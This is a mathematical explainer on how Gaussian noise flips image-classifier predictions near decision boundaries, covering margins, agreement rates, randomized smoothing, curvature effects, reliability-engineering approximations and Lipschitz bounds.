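# How Gaussian Noise Changes a Trained Classifier's Predictions Near Its Decision Boundaries

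## Classifiers, decision boundaries and Gaussian noise

A classifier is a function that assigns every input one class from a fixed list. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns "cat" or "truck". After training, the function is fixed and divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each belonging to one class. Adding Gaussian noise to an input moves it in a random direction. The prediction changes if the input lands in another class's region, so the effect of noise depends on the distance and shape of the borders between regions.

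One reason to study how Gaussian noise affects classifiers is that it can appear in pictures taken in low light (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). Another is security. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to flip the classifier's prediction. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts a defence based on predictions under Gaussian noise among the few that have proved resilient. Researchers have also tried using noise to detect inputs that someone has altered.

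### Scores, boundaries and margins

A typical classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) and *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) both use this set-up. Many models also convert the scores to probabilities, but this keeps their order and so doesn't change the predicted class. The *base classifier*, f, is the trained model as it stands, treated as a function from an input to one class. The *clean prediction*, f(x), is the class it gives to an input x without added noise. A *decision boundary* is a surface in input space where the predicted class changes and two classes tie for the highest score.

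Suppose a classifier f assigns inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, to one of two classes, red or blue. The red score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the blue score is always 10, so the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. At the input (2, 3) the red score is 18, so f predicts red. The *score margin*, m, is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, before conversion to probabilities. In this example, m = 18 − 10 = 8. The *distance margin*, r, is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear two-class classifier with score difference w·x + b, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives this distance as |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so r = 8/√(3² + 4²) = 1.6 in this example. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.04, 1.72), and no move shorter than 1.6 can change the prediction.

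Doubling both scores doubles m to 16 but leaves every prediction and every distance unchanged. A score margin therefore tells us about distance only when there is also a limit on how fast the scores change as the input moves. With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not be the one across the nearest boundary. Suppose a third class, green, has the score 33 − 2x₁ − 8x₂. At (2, 3) green scores 5, well below blue. But red's lead over green, which is 13 at that point, shrinks by 13 for each unit moved in the steepest direction, so the boundary with green is only 13/13 = 1 unit away.

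For a neural network, m can be calculated directly from each prediction, but the distance r is infeasible to compute exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore searched for nearby misclassified points and reported the distance to the closest one they found. This distance is an upper bound on r.

### The length and direction of Gaussian noise

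Isotropic Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of an input x. These numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. The noisy input is x + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I). With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 corresponds to about 25 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

"Isotropic" means equally spread in all directions. The probability density of ε depends only on its length, and from this Vershynin, in *High-Dimensional Probability*, derives that the component of ε along any direction fixed in advance is normal with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. Much of the theory of noisy classifiers relies on this fact.

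The total length of ε, by contrast, grows with dimension. Each squared coordinate averages σ², so in d dimensions the squares add up to about σ²d and the length is close to σ√d. The length also varies little. The sum of squares has standard deviation σ²√(2d), and taking the square root turns this into a spread in length of about σ/√2, whatever the value of d. Nearly all noisy copies of x therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere around x, in what Vershynin describes as a thin shell. Hardly any lie near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region has almost no volume.

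CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. At σ = 0.1 the typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, with a spread of only about 0.07. Ford and colleagues point out that the same σ gives a length of around 0.17 in three dimensions.

So a noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original but has typically moved only about 0.1 towards any one flat boundary. Noise therefore almost never crosses a flat boundary at distance 1, even though that boundary is much closer to the original than the noisy image is. For a single flat boundary, the ratio r/σ alone determines how often the prediction stays the same. For other shapes, the ratio isn't enough. A thin spike of another class's region might come within 0.1 of the input but fill almost none of the space around it.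 Han and colleagues compare two inputs, one with 99% of its neighbourhood classified correctly and the other with only 1%. A worst-case test treats them alike because each has at least one misclassified point nearby.

Cohen and colleagues explain that at moderately high σ, the distributions of natural and noisy images barely overlap, so a classifier trained only on clean images will not necessarily have learned to classify noisy ones. They therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images. A classifier trained this way is *noise-trained*, and results for noise-trained classifiers may not hold for ordinary ones.

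In experiments, the noise that reaches the model is often not exactly Gaussian, because image files cannot hold pixel values below 0 or above 1. The benchmark protocol in *ConwayNet* (2026), for example, clips every noisy value to that range and then rounds it to 8 bits. On a pure black pixel, clipping removes every negative shift, which is half of them. The departure from Gaussian noise grows with σ, which ranges from 0.08 to 1.20 in this protocol.

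### Agreement, majority vote and accuracy

The *agreement rate*, P[f(x + ε) = f(x)], is the probability over the noise that f gives the noisy input the same class as the clean one. Han and colleagues call it average-case robustness. Franceschi and colleagues instead ask how strong the noise must be before the class changes with a given probability. Gaussian noise can in principle move x to any point, so the agreement rate is exactly 1 only if f returns the same class almost everywhere.

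The *majority vote*, also called the smoothed classifier and written g, is the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Despite the name, the winning class needs more votes than any other class but not more than half. If the agreement rate is above one half, g(x) equals f(x). If it is below one half, g(x) differs from f(x) when there are two classes, and may or may not differ when there are more. A *certified radius* is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the vote, and *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

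Accuracy under noise is the probability that f(x + ε) is the correct class. Unlike the agreement rate and the vote, it depends on the true label. Ford and colleagues assume throughout that noise leaves the correct class unchanged, so the correct class for a noisy image of a cat is still "cat". That assumption seems safe at low σ, but less so when the noise is strong enough to hide the cat.

The table shows invented results for three photographs of cats, with ten noisy copies of each.

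| Image | Clean prediction | Predictions for ten noisy copies | Share agreeing with clean prediction | Majority vote | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 4 cat, 3 dog, 3 frog | 4/10 | cat | 4/10 |
| 2 | dog | 9 dog, 1 cat | 9/10 | dog | 1/10 |
| 3 | dog | 6 cat, 3 dog, 1 frog | 3/10 | cat | 6/10 |

For image 1, a single noisy prediction is more likely than not to differ from the clean one, but the vote still returns the clean class. Image 2 has the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy because the model keeps predicting the same wrong class under noise. For image 3, the noise pushes most copies into the correct region, so the vote is correct even though the clean prediction was wrong.

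### Why a fall in accuracy understates the change

Robustness results often give accuracy with and without noise and leave out the agreement rate. The two are connected, but loosely. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, set out the bookkeeping. Let L be the share of predictions that go from right to wrong, G the share that go from wrong to right, and Q the share that go from one wrong class to another. Then:

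- fall in accuracy = L − G
- share of predictions changed = L + G + Q

G and Q cannot be negative, so the share of predictions changed is at least as large as the fall in accuracy. The share can be larger because gains offset losses in the accuracy figure but still count as changes, and because a switch between wrong classes, such as from "dog" to "frog" on a picture of a cat, leaves accuracy the same. In the table, the 30 noisy predictions include 6 losses, 7 gains and 1 switch between wrong classes, so 14 predictions change while accuracy rises from 10/30 to 11/30.

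In experiments by Cha and colleagues, the share of predictions that changed was also much larger than the drop in accuracy. Their classifiers identified an image from the weights of a small network encoding it, and the researchers altered those weights without changing the image. These alterations are not Gaussian noise, but the arithmetic holds for any two sets of predictions on the same inputs. One alteration changed 22.0% of predictions while accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 57.8% to 54.4%. Since L − G = 3.4 and L + G is at most 22.0, losses (L) account for at most 12.7 points, and the other 9.3 or more were gains (G) or switches between wrong classes. A milder alteration changed 7.3% of predictions and barely changed accuracy.

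The share of predictions that change also has an upper limit, which *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) derives for pairs of trained models. Two correct predictions for the same input must agree, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A classifier with 5% error on clean images and 8% under noise has therefore changed between 3% and 13% of its predictions. For a weak classifier, the range is too wide to be very useful. In the 22.0% case above, the accuracy figures alone give a range of 3.4% to 87.8%.

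### Estimating the agreement rate by sampling

For most networks, the agreement rate can't be calculated exactly, but it is easy to estimate. If f gives the clean prediction for k of n copies of the input, each with independently drawn noise, the estimate is k/n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true agreement rate. This is at most 1/(2√n), whatever the dimension of the input. Han and colleagues found that the estimate took around 10,000 samples per input to settle for small image networks, which gives a standard error of at most 0.005.

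A security guarantee requires a lower bound on the probability as well as an estimate. The interval of k/n plus or minus two standard errors fails when every copy agrees, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound avoids this. For a failure probability α, the lower bound is the value of p at which k or more agreements out of n would occur with probability exactly α. For image 2, where nine of ten copies agree, the 95% lower bound is only 0.61.

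When all n copies agree, the condition becomes pⁿ = α, and the bound is α^(1/n). If ten out of ten copies agree, the agreement rate is at least 0.74 with 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, which gives a bound of about 0.99993 when all samples agree. The bound is still below 1, which limits the radius that can be certified by sampling.

The agreement rate counts copies assigned to the clean prediction, which is known before sampling, but the winner of the majority vote has to be chosen from the samples. If the same samples are then used to estimate the winner's probability, a class that won partly by luck will look more probable than it is. Cohen and colleagues therefore pick the candidate class from a first batch of 100 copies and compute the bound from a fresh, much larger batch.

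Sampling has a major strength in that it assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary, but, as Han and colleagues object, it also reveals little about that shape. An agreement rate of 0.9 at one noise level could come from either a flat boundary some distance away or scattered pockets of another class.

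## Flat and gently curved boundaries: agreement from distance

If the decision boundary near an input is flat, the agreement rate depends only on the ratio of the boundary's distance to the noise level. The boundaries of trained networks are not exactly flat, and in thousands of dimensions even a slight bend can change the result completely.

### The flat-boundary formula

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single flat boundary at distance r from the input x. Let n be the boundary's unit normal, pointing from x toward the boundary. A noisy copy x + ε gets the other class if the noise moves it more than r in the direction of n, that is, if n·ε > r. Movement parallel to the boundary doesn't change the class.

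The projection n·ε is the component of the noise along one fixed direction, so it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Dividing it by σ gives a standard normal variable Z, and therefore

agreement rate = P(n·ε < r) = P(Z < r/σ) = Φ(r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is the *flat-boundary formula*. It is exact in any number of dimensions. For an input at distance r = 0.25, it gives:

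| Noise level σ | r/σ | Agreement rate | Flip rate (1 − agreement rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% |

With a single flat boundary, the agreement rate falls towards 50% as σ grows but never reaches it, so the majority vote always equals the clean prediction. A flat boundary is the worst case in the proof of Cohen and colleagues' certificate for the majority vote.

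Solving the formula for the noise level gives r/Φ⁻¹(1 − p) for a flip rate of p, which is 0.43r when p = 1%. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at that level has a length of about 24r.

With more than two classes, x's region can have several flat boundaries, and the prediction changes if the noise moves x across any of them. The flip rate is at least the rate for the nearest boundary alone and at most the sum of the rates for all of them. In the red, blue and green example, the input (2, 3) is 1 unit from the boundary with green and 1.6 units from the one with blue. At σ = 0.5, the green boundary alone gives a flip rate of 2.28%, and the blue one raises it to at most 2.34%.

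Additional boundaries reduce agreement more when they are all about equally close. With a single boundary at distance 0.25 and σ = 0.25, the agreement rate is about 84%. With nine boundaries at that distance, each at right angles to the others, the noise components along their normals are independent, so the rate falls to 0.84⁹, or about 21%.

### The average over many inputs

Across a test set, the average flip rate depends mainly on how many inputs lie very close to a boundary. Let c be the density of distances near zero, so that a share of about ct of the inputs has a boundary within a small distance t. If every input has a flat nearest boundary and the density stays roughly level over a few multiples of σ, then

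average flip rate ≈ ∫₀^∞ c Φ(−r/σ) dr = cσ ∫₀^∞ Φ(−t) dt = cσ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4cσ.

The last integral is the average of max(Z, 0) for a standard normal Z, which equals 1/√(2π).

Suppose 5% of inputs have a boundary within 0.1, so that c = 0.5. At σ = 0.1, the average flip rate is then about 2%. Cutting off the integral at different distances shows that 79% of the flips come from inputs within σ of the boundary and 98% from inputs within 2σ. A change to the model that doubled the median distance but left c the same would therefore have almost no effect on the flip rate at this noise level.

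The average flip rate also changes much more smoothly with noise than a single input's flip rate does. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the average, as long as the density is still level at the larger distances. For one input at r = 0.25, the same increase raises the flip rate from 0.6% to 10.6%, a factor of 17.

This average is a rate of changed predictions, not of lost accuracy.

### How little distance guarantees by itself

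The flat-boundary formula relies on both the distance to the boundary and the boundary's shape. Distance alone guarantees almost nothing about the agreement rate. Suppose the region of x's class is a ball of radius 5 centred on x, and every point outside it belongs to another class. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 5.54, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The ball's radius is more than seven standard deviations below that length, so fewer than one noisy copy in a trillion stays inside the ball and keeps x's class.

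A flat boundary at the same distance gives Φ(5/0.1) = Φ(50), which is practically 100%. Both classifiers have a distance margin of r = 5, so no change shorter than 5 can alter either one's prediction, but this guarantee implies nothing about larger random changes.

Noise shorter than r cannot change the prediction, so the agreement rate is at least P(‖ε‖ < r). The ball has exactly this rate, the lowest of any shape at the same distance. This bound is useful only if r exceeds σ√d. For an input at r = 0.25, σ would have to be below about 0.0045, roughly one step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

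### How a slight bend uses up the distance

Between the flat boundary and the ball lie boundaries that bend gently. Split the noise into its component u along the normal n and the remaining part v, which is parallel to the plane touching the boundary at its nearest point. The part v has d − 1 dimensions. Suppose the boundary bends towards x with the same curvature κ in all of them, where κ is 1 divided by the radius of the sphere that fits the boundary at that point. At a sideways distance ‖v‖ the boundary has come closer by about κ‖v‖²/2, so the noise crosses it if

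u > r − κ‖v‖²/2.

In high dimensions ‖v‖² is nearly constant. It averages σ²(d − 1) and varies little around that value, which means that almost every noisy copy meets the boundary at the same reduced distance. The effective loss of distance is κσ²(d − 1)/2, and

agreement rate ≈ Φ((r − κσ²(d − 1)/2)/σ).

For r = 0.25, σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the results are:

| Radius of curvature (1/κ) | Effective loss of distance | Agreement rate |
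|---|---|---|
| Infinite (flat) | 0 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 99.1% |
| 250 | 0.06 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 83% |
| 61 | 0.25 | about 50% |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.5% |

Noise carries the input about 5.5 units sideways, and over that length a boundary with a radius of 61 comes closer by 5.5²/(2 × 61), or about 0.25, which is the input's entire distance to the boundary. Most people would call this boundary flat, because its radius is 244 times that distance and 11 times the length of the noise. In two dimensions, the same curvature and noise would reduce the distance by less than 0.0001.

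The loss of distance grows with σ², while the typical movement towards the boundary grows with σ, so curvature matters more as noise increases. With a radius of 61, agreement is 99.99% at σ = 0.05, about 50% at σ = 0.1 and about 0.01% at σ = 0.2. A single curved boundary can therefore reduce agreement to far below one half, and the majority vote then differs from the clean prediction. If the boundary bends away from x, the same quantity adds to the distance, and agreement is higher than the flat-boundary formula gives.

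Real boundaries bend by different amounts in different directions. The effective loss is σ²/2 times the sum of the principal curvatures, the curvatures along the boundary's d − 1 main directions, counted as positive for bends towards x and negative for bends away. Bends towards and away from x therefore offset each other, and a strong bend in a few directions has little effect. For example, if the boundary has a radius of curvature of only 5 in ten directions and is flat in all others, the loss is 0.01 and the agreement rate is still 99.2%.

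This approximation fails when the noise is longer than the radius of curvature. For the ball of radius 5, it gives an effective distance of 1.9, or 19σ, so it predicts almost certain agreement when the true agreement rate is almost zero. The formula replaces the sphere with a parabola. The two nearly coincide close to the nearest point, but only the parabola extends to a sideways distance of 5.5.

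### The same calculation in structural engineering

Engineers solve the same geometric problem when they estimate the probability that a structure will fail. They convert uncertain loads and material strengths into independent standard normal variables. A *failure surface* in the space of these variables separates safe combinations from failing ones, and the *reliability index* β is the shortest distance from the origin to that surface. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) explains that if the surface is almost flat, the failure probability is about Φ(−β). Engineers call this estimate the first-order reliability method. Dividing all lengths by σ turns the classifier problem into the engineering one. The input x becomes the origin, β is r/σ, and Φ(−β) is the flip rate from the flat-boundary formula.

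The second-order reliability method adds curvature. Its best-known formula, which Karl Breitung published in 1984, is

failure probability ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ᵢ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

where the κᵢ are the principal curvatures of the failure surface at the point nearest the origin. The sign convention is the opposite of the one used above for classifiers. Here a positive κᵢ means that the surface bends away from the origin, which lowers the failure probability, and a negative one means that it bends towards the origin. Methods of this type are still in use: *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) arrives at equivalent formulas for Gaussian uncertainty in power grids.

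For a classifier boundary that bends towards x with curvature κ in every direction, each κᵢ is −κσ, because dividing lengths by σ multiplies curvatures by σ. Breitung's formula becomes

flip rate ≈ Φ(−r/σ) (1 − rκ)^(−(d−1)/2).

With r = 0.25, σ = 0.1 and a radius of 1,000, this gives a flip rate of 0.91%, close to the 0.95% from the effective-distance calculation. With a radius of 61 it gives about 3.4, which is impossible for a probability.

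The formula breaks down because it is a limit for large β. Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, state that it approaches the exact result as β tends to infinity while each product βκᵢ stays fixed. In the example, β is only 2.5, and the formula multiplies 3,071 small corrections. The formula fails completely for the ball, because every factor in Breitung's product divides by zero. *SORM*, a manual page for the OpenTURNS software library, measures curvature after rescaling the surface to distance 1 from the origin, and on that scale the ball's curvatures are all −1.

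Zhao and Ono compared Breitung's formula and three others with exact results. All four were accurate when there were few variables or the surface was nearly flat. Breitung's formula had large errors when the surface bent towards the origin and the number of variables was relatively large. When some curvatures were positive and others negative, all the formulas had significant errors, including a new one that Zhao and Ono proposed. These tests used at most a few dozen variables, while even a small image has thousands.

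A formula that suits images better comes from Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation*, who let the number of variables grow instead of β. By the central limit theorem, the combined effect of many small bends is then approximately normal. In the notation for classifiers, Adhikari's result is

flip rate ≈ Φ(−(r − κσ²(d − 1)/2) / (σ√(1 + κ²σ²(d − 1)/2))).

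The numerator is the effective distance from the previous calculation. The square root accounts for the small variation in ‖v‖² and is only 1.002 in the example with radius 61. Adhikari derived the formula for surfaces that bend away from the origin, but the averaging argument also applies to surfaces that bend toward it. In a test with 250 curved directions, the formula closely matched simulated failure probabilities.

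### Fawzi and colleagues on the curvature of networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how curved a classifier's boundary can be before distance stops predicting its behaviour under random noise. They pick a random direction and move along it, forwards or backwards, until the class changes. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the starting point, the distance travelled is r divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the boundary's normal. In a high-dimensional space with d dimensions, the cosine is typically around 1/√d, so the distance travelled is on the order of r√d.

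They also studied semi-random noise, a mixture of random and worst-case noise in which one picks a random m-dimensional subspace and looks for the nearest class change within it. The expected distance to that change is r√(d/m), which equals the ordinary distance margin r when m = d and the random-direction distance r√d when m = 1. If m is 1% of d, the distance is only about 10r, so noise that is almost entirely random but slightly optimised can change the class while still being small.

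To extend these results to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define curvature using balls that touch the boundary. At each boundary point, they consider the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one class's region. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius of these balls over the whole boundary between the two classes. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a spherical one of radius R has κ = 1/R. The definition applies to one pair of classes at a time, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not affect κ.

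Their theorem requires

κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂d),

where ζ₂ depends on m and on the failure probability δ that one accepts. Under this condition, curvature lowers the flat-boundary lower limit by at most a factor of 0.875 and raises the upper limit by at most a factor of 1.45.

For a single random direction, the condition is extremely strict. With m = 1 and δ = 0.05, ζ₂ is about 1,087. For an input at r = 0.25 in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem would require a radius of curvature of more than 4 million, although curvature with a radius of 1,000 had little effect in the calculation above. The theorem's limits on the distance to the class change are also wide. For a flat boundary, they place it between 0.31r√d and 33r√d with at least 90% probability, while the exact central 90% range is 0.51r√d to 16r√d. The theorem is more useful for showing that the allowed curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as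 it does in the effective-distance formula.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the r√(d/m) prediction on four networks, with 1,000 random samples for each. They divided the measured distance by the predicted one, so a perfect prediction gives 1. In the smallest subspaces, with m equal to 1% of d, the averages and standard deviations were:

| Network | Images | Measured distance ÷ predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
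| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F | ImageNet (large photographs) | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

This test is more likely to detect a curved boundary on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. If a CIFAR-10 boundary bent towards x equally in every direction, just enough to lower agreement from 99.4% to 50%, as the radius of 61 did, the ratio would fall to about 0.85. The measured average of 1.10 is therefore evidence against such curvature in the CIFAR-10 network, although both distances came from an approximate search that can overestimate them. ImageNet has about 150,000 dimensions, so much less curvature is enough to lower agreement to 50%. That curvature would lower the ratio only to 0.996, so the ImageNet results can't rule it out.

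The researchers also plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, each containing the shortest path to the boundary and a random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight except at the corners between classes. They used plots because κ is difficult to estimate in high dimensions, and they note that the curvature of a slice is not the κ in their theorem. Slices along random directions are still quite informative for Gaussian noise, because the effective loss depends on the average curvature over all directions, and in high dimensions the curvature along one random direction is usually close to that average. The slice has to extend as far sideways as the noise does, which in the CIFAR-10 example means following the boundary for 5.5 units and detecting a bend of 0.25.

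### Franceschi and colleagues on boundaries between two planes

Franceschi and colleagues replaced the limit on curvature with a condition that also covers boundaries with kinks, which many neural networks have because they are built from piecewise linear functions. Take the plane that touches the boundary at the point nearest x. Place one parallel plane slightly closer to x, at distance (1 − γ)r, and another slightly further away, at (1 + γ)r. The classifier is *locally approximately flat* at x, with parameters γ and η, if two things hold within distance η of x:

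- every point on x's side of the closer plane has the same class as x
- every point beyond the further plane has a different class.

The boundary can have any shape between the two planes. If γ = 0 and η is infinite, it is exactly flat.

The condition leads directly to limits on the agreement rate. Noise shorter than η can change the prediction only after crossing the closer plane, and always changes it after crossing the further one. Therefore

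Φ((1 − γ)r/σ) − P(‖ε‖ > η) ≤ agreement rate ≤ Φ((1 + γ)r/σ) + P(‖ε‖ > η).

With r = 0.25, σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the agreement rate for a CIFAR-10 image is between 97.7% and 99.9%, provided that η is at least about 5.8. "Locally" is therefore slightly misleading, because the boundary has to stay between the planes out to 23 times its distance from x. A boundary that bends towards x equally in all directions does so only if its radius of curvature is at least about 340.

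Franceschi and colleagues state their theorem in terms of noise strength. Let σₚ be the lowest noise level at which the class changes with probability p. For isotropic noise and p below 1/6, the theorem gives

(1 − γ)r/√(2 ln(2/p)) ≤ σₚ ≤ (1 + γ)r/√(1 − √(4.5p)),

provided that η is large enough. For an exactly flat boundary, a separate theorem replaces 2/p with 1/p and 4.5p with 3p. At a flip rate of 1%, the limits compare with the exact value as follows:

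| | Noise level σₚ at p = 1% |
|---|---|
| Exact, flat boundary | 0.43r |
| Theorem for flat boundaries | 0.33r to 1.10r |
| Theorem for locally approximately flat boundaries, γ close to 0 | 0.31r to 1.13r |

The limits are correct but loose, especially at the upper end. For a flat boundary, the true flip rate is 18% at σ = 1.10r and 0.12% at σ = 0.33r. The limits are loose because the proof uses general-purpose inequalities. For isotropic noise, the direct limits on the agreement rate are much tighter. The theorem also requires a very flat boundary, with η more than 60 times r for a CIFAR-10 image and p = 1%.

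The theorem also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, its standard deviation along the normal n is √(nᵀΣn), which replaces σ in the flat-boundary formula. Noise restricted to a few pixels is therefore harmless if the normal has almost no component on those pixels, and very damaging if the normal is concentrated on them.

Franceschi and colleagues tested this on VGG-19 with 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with a variance proportional to brightness, and scaled it to keep the total variance the same for every image. They then searched for the noise strength at which 15% of predictions changed. If the boundary's normal points in a typical direction, this strength should be between ½r√d and 2r√d, and its value under the flat-boundary formula is 0.96r√d. Most measurements were roughly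 within the predicted range, but for images with large white areas the strength was above the upper limit. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction of the boundary is not random with respect to them.

Their other experiments used non-Gaussian noise, drawn uniformly from balls of several shapes, with a flip rate of 1.5%. They first fitted one constant to results from a linear classifier for handwritten digits, where r can be calculated exactly. Using the same constant, they accurately predicted how much noise VGG-19 could tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs. For noise from an ordinary round ball, the fitted rule gives a tolerated radius of 0.51r√d, compared with 0.46r√d from the flat-boundary calculation.

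In another test, most of 8,000 photographs kept their predicted class when their brightness values were rounded to 3 bits each. Rounding errors resemble small random noise, so this result is expected if the boundaries are nearly flat.

The VGG-19 results support near-flatness on average but are weaker evidence about individual images. The values of r came from a search algorithm and may be too large. Any result within a factor of two of r√d passed the Gaussian test, which is a wide margin, since a flat boundary gives a flip rate of 2.3% at σ = ½r and 31% at σ = 2r. Ford and colleagues made a closer comparison with the flat-boundary formula in 2019, using equal noise on every pixel.

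## Classifiers whose scores change slowly: agreement from a score margin

If there is a limit on how fast a classifier's scores change, the score margin guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary. The same limit guarantees a high agreement rate, but only if the average score margin under noise remains well above zero.

### From score margin to distance

Let k = f(x) be the clean prediction. For any input z, let m(z) be the score of class k minus the highest score of any other class. At x this is the score margin m, and it is negative wherever another class wins. The *Lipschitz constant* L of the margin is the smallest number for which

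|m(z) − m(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all inputs z and z′.

L is therefore the steepest slope of the margin anywhere. It refers to the input that receives the noise, so a preprocessing step that stretches the pixel values multiplies L by the same factor. At the boundary the margin is zero. Going there from x uses up the whole of m, at a rate of at most L per unit of distance, and so

r ≥ m/L.

Doubling all the scores doubles both m and L, so this bound doesn't change. In the example with red and blue, red's lead changes by at most 5 per unit, so the bound is 8/5 = 1.6, which is the exact distance to the boundary. Adding green raises L to 13 and lowers the bound to 8/13, about 0.62, although the nearest boundary is 1 unit away. The bound is loose because it combines the small lead over blue with the steep slope of the lead over green.

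Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship to certify large networks and to train networks with larger guaranteed distances. Their guaranteed distance is m divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) uses a factor of 2 instead, which holds for a family of ways to measure length but is looser for Euclidean distance.

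### From average margin to agreement rate

Gaussian noise in high dimensions is usually much longer than m/L, so the distance bound rarely covers it. A different property of Lipschitz functions helps here. Under Gaussian noise, their values stay close to their average, whatever the number of dimensions. This is called *Gaussian concentration*. If M is the average of m(x + ε) over the noise, then for any t > 0

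P(m(x + ε) ≤ M − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

*Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (2022) gives the two-sided version, which has an extra factor of 2 because it also counts values far above the average. Only low values can change a prediction. The clean class loses only if the margin falls to zero or below, which means falling at least M below its average. Setting t = M gives

agreement rate ≥ 1 − exp(−M²/(2L²σ²)), provided that M > 0.

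For M = 2, L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 4/(2 × 0.25) = 8. Since e⁻⁸ is about 0.00034, the agreement rate is at least 99.966%. A flat boundary with the same average margin and slope would be at distance 2, where the agreement rate is Φ(4), or 99.997%. The general bound therefore allows about ten times as many flips as occur in the flat case.

When M is above about 1.18Lσ, the bound exceeds one half, so the majority vote equals the clean prediction. Defining the margin with the true class instead of the predicted class gives a bound on accuracy under noise.

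M has to be estimated from noisy copies. One could instead count how many copies keep the clean prediction, which doesn't require L, but knowing L makes each copy much more informative. The average margin of n copies is a Lipschitz function of all their noise, with constant L/√n, so with confidence 1 − α, M is at least the sample average minus Lσ√(2 ln(1/α)/n). Suppose 100 copies have an average margin of 2, with L = 1 and σ = 0.5 as before. At 99.9% confidence, M is at least 1.81 and the agreement rate is at least 99.86%. Counting guarantees only 93.3% at the same confidence, even if all 100 copies keep the clean prediction.

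### Spread and shift

The bound depends on the average margin under noise, not on the clean margin m. The Lipschitz constant does limit the difference between them:

|M − m| ≤ L × (average length of ε) ≤ Lσ√d.

With L = 1, σ = 0.5 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this limit is about 28, so a clean margin of 2 is compatible with any average from about −26 to 30.

Noise can flip a prediction in two ways. It can *spread* the margins of the noisy copies around their average, so that some fall below zero, or it can *shift* the average itself. The table shows three classifiers with the same clean margin at σ = 0.5:

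| How the margin changes around x | Clean margin | Average under noise | Standard deviation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 along one direction | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 99.997% |
| Slope 4 along one direction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 84% |
| Falls with slope 1 in every direction away from x | 2 | −25.7 | 0.35 | practically 0% |

The second classifier loses agreement because noise spreads out its margins, and the third because noise shifts its margins down. The third has L = 1, like the first, and its margins vary even less than the first's, but they cluster far below zero. Its clean class occupies a ball of radius 2 around x.

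The *Gaussian–Poincaré inequality* limits the spread:

variance of m(x + ε) ≤ σ² × (average squared slope under noise) ≤ L²σ².

The standard deviation is therefore at most Lσ, or 0.5 for L = 1, regardless of the dimension d. The bound on the shift is √d times larger. Averaging over many noisy copies removes the spread but not the shift, because the sample average converges to M, not m.

The loss of distance caused by a curved boundary is an example of a shift. For a smooth margin and weak noise, the shift is about σ²/2 times the sum of the margin's second derivatives over all coordinates. If the margin has slope L towards a boundary that bends towards x with curvature κ in every sideways direction, the average margin falls by Lκσ²(d − 1)/2, which is L times the effective loss of distance calculated earlier.

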